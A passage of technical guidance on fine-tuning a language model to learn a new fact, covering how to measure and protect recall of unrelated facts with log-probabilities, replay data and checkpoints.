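The unrelated facts should include some that the model recalls unreliably. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by about 21 percentage points on "maybe known" facts, compared with 13 on highly known ones. Log-probabilities are useful here because a real two-point loss in accuracy would be hard to tell from chance with 400 facts and a true accuracy of 95%.

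The developer should test recall of unrelated facts often during the first hundred steps, when it can collapse. If the correct answer still ranks above others of the same kind, a shared shift may be hiding it, and recall may recover as training continues. If other answers of the same kind start to overtake it, the developer should add more replay or return to an earlier checkpoint. If the model stops making progress on the new fact, the developer should look for the old temperature in the replay text and remove it before training further.
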